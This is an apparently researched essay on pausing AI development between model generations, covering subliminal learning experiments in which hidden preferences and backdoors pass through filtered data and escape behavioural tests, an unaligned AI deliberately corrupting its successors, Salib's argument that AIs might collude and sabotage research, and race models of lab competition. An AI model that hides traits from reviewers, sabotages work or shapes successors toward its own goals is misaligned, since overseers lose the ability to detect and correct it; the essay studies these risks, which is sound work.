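Apollo Research anticipated much of this in April 2025. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that the most advanced future systems would first be used inside the companies that made them, so internal deployment would be a key source of both benefits and risks. They worried that a misaligned system might work on AI research and that a company might gather great power unseen. Their recommendations include rules on who may use an internal system and for what purposes.

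Apollo Research argued that companies have strong incentives to deploy AI systems internally, because doing so lets them automate the work of AI researchers, their scarcest resource, out of sight of competitors and regulators. Apollo expected the chance for effective policy to shrink as these incentives grew, and warned that some systems might never be released.

Oversight has improved since then. OpenAI now reviews models before staff use them widely, California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and outside evaluators work on site. But outsiders still have no say before a company starts using a model internally. In August, according to Axios, the US government was developing a process to evaluate models before release but had not settled who would review them or for how long. Regardless of those details, a review tied to release would have come too late for Mythos Preview.

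A trigger based on capability avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level. OpenAI announced the decision in *Path to Astra* on September 1, two days before the launch and 25 days after it first said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for that decision before tightening security, the strictest rules would have covered internal work for only two days before release.

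For the feedback loop, the most useful measure of generation time is the time from one model's first internal use to its successor's, so it would help if developers published those dates. Release dates can mislead, because a company that releases small updates every few weeks may seem to have a very fast loop when it doesn't, and one that stops releasing models would seem to have stopped improving them even if it was still doing so internally.

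## When one model builds and checks the next

Once staff start using a new model, much of its work goes into building the next one. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, an automated Claude reviewer reads the changes, and Claude models judge other Claude models' performance. People still start each training run and can refuse to start another. But if the outgoing model wrote the training program, produced the practice problems and helped design the tests, a good test result is weaker evidence than it seems. A boundary between generations protects people from a fault only if whoever examines the new model doesn't share that fault.

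Two checkers that each miss 10% of serious faults will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they will miss the same 10%, and the second check will raise confidence without catching any more faults.

### How a fault can pass on

A model's faults can pass to the next model by accident in several ways. If developers continue training the old model instead of starting from scratch, the new version begins with the old one's weights and whatever tendencies they contain. If the old model writes example answers or grades the new model's attempts, its preferences become part of what the new model learns. The old model may also write a reward program with a loophole, as people have often done, and the new model can learn to exploit it even if nothing was wrong with its pretraining. Tests that the old model writes may leave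 out the situations in which it behaves badly.

Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as each generation builds the next, until people lose control. For that to happen, each generation must on average pass on more misalignment than it received. Suppose a model acts against its instructions in one task out of 10,000. If that rate doubles with each generation, it reaches about one in ten after ten generations, whereas if it halves, it falls to about one in ten million.

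In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord raises the worse possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI after it. An accidental fault may fade because nothing maintains it, but a deliberate one could persist because each corrupted model would have the same reason as the last to pass it on and hide it.

Having many generations helps catch a hidden fault, but only if the checks are independent. If an outside examiner has just a 20% chance of finding the fault in each new model, the chance that it survives ten examinations is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If one of the corrupted models does the examining, ten examinations may be no better than none.

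### Owls in the numbers

People might hope to block inherited faults by filtering the old model's output before the new one trains on it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that this can fail, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love some animal, such as cats.
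2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A "student" model trains on what is left, typically 10,000 examples, without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, the rate rose as high as 50.4% when training and testing both used Qwen's standard opening instruction, and 97.9% when both used one that called the model ChatGPT. Cloud and colleagues found that computer code and written reasoning could also carry traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites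 other work in which abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off) passed from teacher to student in the same way.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose teacher and student begin as the same model, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Its outputs change by roughly JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to the weights. A small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change and Δ is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. So whatever the data are about, imitating the teacher either moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was. This isn't guaranteed for a student that starts with different weights, because its J is different.

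Cloud and colleagues accordingly found that transfer mostly failed between models with different origins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for Qwen and OLMo, a model from another developer. It tested three animals, with each model taking a turn as teacher, and no student's rate rose by more than 1.3 percentage points. Even when teacher and student share an origin, the effect varies by model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect in Qwen, but finds a weaker one in Google's Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

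Preferences can also sometimes pass between models without a shared origin. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They measured how often a student came to like the teacher's favorite animal more than every control student did. With identical models, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different data order, it happened in 19% of runs, and the median increase was under one point.

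The second experiment is more worrying for AI development. The student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Developers increasingly use this method in post-training. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and a shared origin did not consistently help the transfer.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. It is therefore unclear how strong the effect would be in a frontier model. A liking for owls is also very different from a disposition to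 deceive, but the experiments do show that reading training data is not enough to rule out that it will pass on a hidden trait.

### Over several generations

Most of these experiments cover a single step, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained only on numbers produced by the one before. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the unmodified model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Two of the three lineages came from teachers chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so the preference might disappear sooner with other teachers.

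The preference could also be present without showing up in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers. Yet their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers on every prompt. When the researchers added the tenth-generation models' shift to the untouched model, it mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, still without the standard instruction. Reviewers who tested only behavior, and only without that instruction, would have passed all three models.

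The fading eases the worry that traits will compound from one generation to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found much the same with traits that were openly present in the text. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, and trained each generation on the output of the last. When every generation restarted from the original model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. In one group of 270 trials, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12.

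The result changed when each generation kept the previous one's weights. Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer some answers over others, always treating the newest model's answers as better, to imitate users who like each update more than the original. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting from the original weights almost always prevented this. Cursor's frequent updates to Composer resemble the riskier arrangement, because each checkpoint builds on the last and learns from users' reactions. Growing traits often made the models less coherent, which would help people notice, but coherence fell less in this kind of training than in the others.

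### What a fresh start removes

These results are a reason to value separate pretraining runs for safety, apart from the time they take. A model that starts from new random weights doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights, and hidden signals in unrelated data affect it much less, though its predecessor can still influence it through other channels.

| What the old model supplies | What carries the fault | Does fresh pretraining remove it? |
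|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The weights themselves | Yes |
| Unrelated data, such as numbers | Hidden statistical patterns | Largely |
| Word-by-word probabilities | The teacher's preferences | Apparently not |
| Ordinary text and worked answers | Content and style | No |
| Training code and reward programs | Bugs, loopholes or sabotage | No |
| Tests and reviews | Gaps in what they cover | No |

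Two studies that Tang and colleagues cite report that even filtered text can carry a preference from one model family to another. Code may be the harder problem, because a program that rewards confident answers, right or wrong, would make any model overconfident, regardless of the model's origins. A developer who replaced every weight but kept that program would get the same fault again.

The company therefore has to divide the work so that the checks are independent. It could keep some tests that the outgoing model has never seen, have people or a model of different origin check the reward programs, and record which model wrote each piece of code and data, though all of this slows development.

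### Whether an AI would want a successor

The danger discussed so far is that an AI passes on too much of itself to its successor. An AI with goals of its own might face the opposite risk, that its successor won't share them.

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to avoid this by design. It would judge each proposed change by its current goals, and a change to those goals would normally score badly because a later version with different goals would stop pursuing the current ones. Such a program could rewrite itself many times and keep the same goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still predicts that AIs able to improve themselves will do so, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. It suggests that they might learn to edit their own weights, or invent a kind of AI that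 is easier to understand.

Present-day training offers no such continuity. A new model's goals come from its data and rewards, and its predecessor can't simply copy its own across, because nobody knows how to read goals from billions of weights. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, concludes that a capable AI would have good reason not to build a better one. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, first posted the paper in May 2023. He uses words such as "fear" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act. The argument has three premises:

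1. A more capable AI threatens a less capable one in the same way that it threatens people.
2. An AI able to improve itself will probably recognize this threat before it can remove it.
3. AIs that want to avoid improvement can hold back together.

For the first premise, Salib imagines a company that rewards an AI for making paper clips. The AI comes to value bending metal, because that is how it earned its rewards. It then trains a stronger successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The company gets more paper clips, but the first AI now has a powerful rival for its metal. Something similar has happened on a small scale. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce, and it went on collecting keys when it had far more than it could use. Salib thinks an AI that retrained its own weights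 would run the same risk, because its goals might change.

The argument's weak point is that many improvements carry little of the risk of training a successor. An AI could get faster chips, better tools or a better scaffold without retraining anything. It could also run copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is less risky, but points out that building it would be slow and hard to hide. He also warns that copies might compete if each valued only its own output. Still, an AI that refused to train a successor could become considerably more capable.

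The second premise depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI with itself. Of the six possible orders, three lead to rapid improvement without a pause. Salib expects the abilities to arrive from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with different goals is dangerous, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would then stop improving at roughly human level until it had solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it first.

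No such plateau has appeared in the 2026 evidence. Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August, and METR found progress speeding up. That doesn't refute Salib, who was writing about AIs with their own goals and explicitly excluded systems that people use as tools to improve AI. But if today's models are mostly such tools, an intelligence explosion could progress far before his argument applied. The pause would also end once an AI learned to align its successors with itself, even if its own goals were bad for people.

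Salib supports the third premise by suggesting that AIs might cooperate more easily than people. They could show each other their code or recognize exact copies of themselves, and there would be few of them at first. They might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. It is hard to welcome this as a safeguard, because people would find it very difficult to distinguish from the sabotage they most need to prevent.

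A later essay, *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, adapts the argument to separate generations. It points out that today's models are building their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that the company will discard each model when the next arrives. Readers objected that an AI might go ahead because a rival company's AI would do so anyway, and that developers could train refusals away. One reader replied that such training might not work if the model can tell training from real use. Another described a tabletop exercise in which the AIs, all misaligned, declined to start an intelligence explosion because they doubted they could control the result. People were presumably playing the AIs, so the exercise shows that the reasoning is natural, but not that a model would follow it.

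The prospect of replacement can also give a model a reason to help build its successor. If a model will be replaced within months whether or not it helps, its choice is whether to help shape the successor. A model that cared about its goals might therefore take the work eagerly and try to pass those goals on, which is the corruption that Ord fears.

Anthropic says a better outcome is possible, in which models that can't solve alignment are wise enough to halt development, but people would still have to listen. One reader of the essay doubted that a company would stop because its automated safety researcher told it to, since the strongest arguments might be hard for people to follow and managers would be under pressure to train the objection out. Companies would do better to investigate such a refusal, but they can't count on a model to refuse.

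### Going back to an earlier model

When a new model turns out to have a fault, people can return to a saved older one, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Experiments by Roe and colleagues lend this some support, since restarting from the original weights usually kept traits from growing.

If a fault enters with the third generation and nobody notices until the eighth, people have to go back to the second, the last clean model. Restoring its weights isn't enough, because all the code, data and tests that the later models produced are also suspect and could reintroduce the fault in the next training run. Records of which model produced what are easy to keep from the start but very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

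At the current pace of research, a model from two months ago is only somewhat weaker than the newest one, and most companies could manage with it for a while. The faster research goes, the more capability a company gives up by going back to an older model, and the more tempting it becomes to patch the new one instead.

An older model can also help check a newer one. It can't have a fault that first arose after its own training, so it is a more independent checker than another copy of the new model. But it doesn't protect against faults it passed on to the new model. To catch those, people need a model of different origin or must do the checking themselves. The older model is also weaker and may not understand what the new one is doing. The method that Claude agents found for using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

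Saved models are useful for comparison even when they are too weak to judge newer ones. Vo and colleagues could detect the silent preference for owls only because they still had the original model and the first teachers that preferred owls, so they could measure how far each later model had moved from the original towards those teachers. It also helped that they knew to look for owls.

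## Competition and the cost of stopping

A developer can keep its old models, test each new one carefully and still start the next training run on schedule because it fears a rival will. The argument for natural pause points depends on people having the time, authority and will to act on what they find, and competition can weaken their will even when they have the other two. OpenAI could absorb about 25 days of training pauses in 2026. Whether it could absorb three months, or would choose to, depends on how far ahead it is and what it expects its rivals to do.

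### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

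A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot of ground by skipping precautions when µ is small.

Armstrong and his colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen safety s, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

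s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals lower s because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Every team reasons in this way, and one of them does win.

Information makes things worse in most cases. The table shows the chance of a disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1, calculated with the formulas in the report.

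| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is known, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e (capped at 1), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The smaller its lead, the more risk it must take to stay ahead. Teams that know no one's capability can't respond to a close rival in this way.

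Adding teams can, however, lower the risk slightly when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals', halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

The model is greatly simplified. Each team chooses one level of safety, the first AI ends the race, and no team can pause partway to examine what it has built. But the model's rule for the leader still applies to pauses, since a company with a long lead can be more cautious than one with a rival just behind it.

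### What a lead is worth

Companies and commentators usually measure a lead in months, which becomes ambiguous once AI speeds up research. Suppose a leader runs its research at ten times normal speed for two months, making 20 months of normal progress, and then stops to examine the result. A rival that started three months behind and kept working at normal speed is then 21 months of normal progress behind.

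| What the rival does after the leader stops | Time until it draws level |
|---|---|
| Stays at normal speed | 21 months |
| Works at twice normal speed | 10.5 months |
| Automates as the leader did, three months later | 3 months |
| Works at ten times normal speed at once | 2.1 months |

How long the leader can stop without losing its lead depends on whether the rival also automates its research. If the rival never does, the leader could spend a year and a half on tests and still be ahead. If the rival automates in the same way, it needs one more month at normal speed and two at ten times that speed to catch up, so the leader has three months, the same as if it had stopped before speeding up at all.

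The leader also has to guess which case it is in, because it can test a rival's released models but not the ones the rival uses internally. The leader's own research may also help the rival catch up. If somebody steals the leader's research methods on the day it stops, the 21 months could shrink to 2.1, so good security lets the leader pause for longer before the rival catches up.

A leader that pauses until its rival catches up can still win the race, because it can restart at ten times normal speed. But a tie is the most dangerous position in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the level of safety a leader can maintain without falling behind drops to zero along with its lead. A pause that uses up the whole lead should therefore produce a lasting improvement in safety or an agreement with the rival.

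### When rivals can respond to each other

Real companies can change speed as they learn about each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop, or move at any speed up to a maximum, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's capabilities. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

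The firms' behavior depends on how large that risk is:

- when it is low, the firms race;
- when it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

Pacing here means that the leading firm goes a certain distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Neither firm needs a government to force it to do this, which counts against the view that competing companies will never stop. But the firms have to believe the risk is high, and executives who see the same test results may disagree about that.

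Fudenberg and Koh seem to contradict the older model on the effect of information. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because the firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. The models differ because teams that choose their safety level only once can use news of a rival's strength only to take more risks, whereas firms that can respond to each other can use it to punish cheating. AI companies can respond to each other, so the gap of at least 70 days between internal use and general release of a Mythos-class model would make a truce harder to maintain.

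An experiment with human players suggests that a trailing AI company may be harder to stop than the leader. In each round of the game, a player chooses a safe move, which advances them one step, or an unsafe one, which advances them one and a half (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end wins a prize. Unsafe moves increase the chance that a player loses everything. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players turned to unsafe moves when they fell behind.

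The same work also models two players who must each play either safe or unsafe throughout. Both play unsafe when constant unsafe play carries less than about a 51% chance of losing everything, and both play safe when that chance is above about 92%. In between, each does best by copying the other, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case. A 51% chance of ruin is a very high threshold for considering caution, although the figure depends on the size of the prize in this particular game.

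In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) works through a case in which three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to serve their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

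The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model's own result is the very large gap between racing and coordination. By Gan's formula, a takeoff of 69 months would require labs to cut the share of their computing that goes to capability research from 50% to roughly 0.06%. Halving the share would delay the end of the takeoff by only about four months, because the supply of computing keeps doubling every six months. The common rule is therefore much closer to a halt than to a modest slowdown.

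In Gan's model, labs race because each counts only its own share of the loss from a catastrophe that would ruin them all, and because each wants the prize for arriving first. On average, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only partway, so the industry gains much less safety than it would from a rule that applied to every lab.

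Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead. Real companies would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. Still, companies worried about racing usually want to keep their methods secret, and this result goes against that instinct.

### Signs of pressure on safeguards

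Competition can shorten a review without anyone deciding to abandon it. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing, and The Decoder, a technology news site, mentions reports from that April that safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4. In the version of its Preparedness Framework published the same month, OpenAI wrote that it could now deploy better models more often than ever, and therefore needed automated tests that suited a faster schedule, with occasional deeper investigations to check them. The release schedule thus determined how long the tests could take. Automated tests may well find more in a day than people used to find in a week, but a company that took pausing seriously would still want to schedule its releases around the time testing needs.

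Under the framework's competitor clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI says publicly that it is making the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

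Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The conditions prevent OpenAI from simply copying a careless rival, and the public announcement would give outsiders a chance to protest. However, the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to whatever the rival does, so one reckless company could let every developer with a similar clause drop to just above its own level. Because the clause also covers Critical capabilities, it could apparently weaken the standard OpenAI must meet before it lifts a halt on development.

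Anthropic's promises have become more conditional. It dropped its commitment to pause training in February, and in June it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress across the industry, though he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

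On November 30, Amodei announced two measures that Anthropic would take alone. It would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. Companies have seldom separated work on a successor from other internal use in this way. But the wait is a delay rather than a pause point, because the promise as worded sets only a waiting time and no test that the model must pass. Unless somebody objects, research use begins on the fifteenth day.

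In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He supposes that once AI starts improving itself, six more generations would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days per generation, which would add 360 to 540 days over the same six. The difference roughly measures how much longer Anthropic is willing to wait if its rivals have to wait too.

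Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delays to cost the company much. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and some investors may have thought, as Häggström did, that the promises were too small to matter.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

Many people at leading AI companies want to be able to slow down. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of these companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,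 which calls it the most important open letter in years.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers wanted the ability to brake, not a pause, and that they disagreed about when to use it. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company gives up very little by endorsing a request for tools that don't exist yet.

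By September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman raised a joint pause with OpenAI's staff that month but admitted that competitors might refuse. Altman and Elon Musk also responded favorably to Amodei's essay.

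Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone held back, but each does better by continuing whatever the others do. If so, statements of support achieve almost nothing without enforcement. In Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case, however, a firm prefers to pace if it expects its rival to pace. Public statements could then help by changing what companies expect, if the companies can check on each other afterwards. The leaders' remarks fit the intermediate case better, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want to continue even if it knew the others had stopped. But such remarks are easy to make, and OpenAI released two Astra models in the months after its employees signed the statement.

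Some people distrust calls for a slowdown because of who makes them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A shared limit on the pace of development could protect the companies already ahead. It might also break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

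The US government did bring the companies together that month. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary safety commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The government's aim was not to slow the companies down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

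Gan expects the accord to have no effect on the race, because each lab can still choose its speed and would gain as much as before from going faster. Audits could still make each lab safer at a given speed. But in Gan's model, even forcing every lab to spend a quarter of its computing on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

### What a coordinated pause would require

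Before the current alarm, *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers pause together if tests of a model reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey did not ask the harder question of whether labs would pause while a rival kept going.

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic set out what it thinks a meaningful pause needs:

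- several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier take part;
- those labs are in more than one country;
- they all stop under the same conditions;
- each can verify that the others have really stopped;
- the agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic accepts that one lab could pause immediately without a global agreement, but thinks this would accomplish much less, since it would mainly change who is in front. The lead example partly supports this, because a leader whose rival automates its research would lose its lead within three months. But three months is longer than any training pause with a definite end that OpenAI or Anthropic announced in 2026, so the lack of a global agreement doesn't explain why those pauses were so short. A leader could use part of its lead to pause while negotiations continue.

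Racing also makes these conditions harder to meet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Self-interest might still bring governments together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model of two countries in which self-interest can favor a moratorium.

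### Whether outsiders could see a training run

Boundaries between models ought to make an agreement easier to check. A rule that nobody may start a large pretraining run before a certain date is much more definite than a rule that research must go more slowly. Breaking the pretraining rule requires many chips and a lot of electricity for weeks. Inspectors need to check only whether the run is happening, without judging how clever the developer's algorithms are.

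Long runs also give inspectors more time. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 2% chance of detecting a secret run on any given day. They would have an 84% chance of catching a 90-day run (1 − 0.98^90), but only a 25% chance of catching a 14-day run. As research speeds up and runs get shorter, this advantage of separate generations shrinks, unless inspections improve as fast as training does.

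Anthropic is less hopeful about detection. It points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that chips and electricity have many other uses, and that a developer has a huge incentive to cheat secretly because it could take the lead. Outsiders might see that a data center's chips are busy without being able to tell whether they are training a new model or serving customers. Reinforcement learning would be especially hard to recognize from outside because, like serving customers, it consists largely of a model producing output. So a pause could be easiest to check at the start of pretraining and much harder during the later training that now supplies many of the gains.

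Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace, because people inside a company can see what its chips are doing. They could confirm that the company had stopped without telling its rivals how capable its models are, which would avoid some of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in shared information. But a government has to let the evaluators in. Amodei leaves agreement with authoritarian states to the last of his three steps, and acknowledges that their compliance would be hard to verify.

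Verification would also have to be fast. If everyone else had stopped and one developer secretly ran its research at ten times normal speed, it could make up a three-month deficit in about nine days. Monthly inspections would probably come too late.

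## Limits set by capability instead of by generation

A company that keeps improving one model, or starts its next training run before testing the last model, can gain a great deal of capability without reaching a point where anyone has to decide whether to continue. A capability limit would set a pause point at a chosen level of capability, however the company reached it. This requires a way to measure capability, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to do that.

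### A limit on how well models predict text

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text.

Models read and write text in tokens, and at each point the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then for a text of N tokens

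log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model gave four correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.04)/4, or about 0.80, and the perplexity is about 2.2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Log-perplexity is the same thing as pretraining loss when it describes a model fresh from pretraining.

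The table gives some of the values for OpenAI's models. Most come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, and the first two come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column shows scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | not given |
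| GPT-4 | 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not given |

These small differences compound over a long text. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model at 0.70 would assign a typical 100-token passage about 450 times the probability that GPT-6.2 Astra does. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

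Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until, in his words, their "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Further limits and milestones would follow. He also wants developers to have shared rules for testing such models by the time anyone first uses them, including internally.

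A limit like this would fit the definition of a pause point. Pretraining would stop by default at the agreed level, and people would have a model just short of it to examine. The limit could take effect partway through a run, because loss falls gradually during pretraining and staff can stop at the checkpoint where the loss reaches the limit.

But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of new abilities, not a proposed limit.

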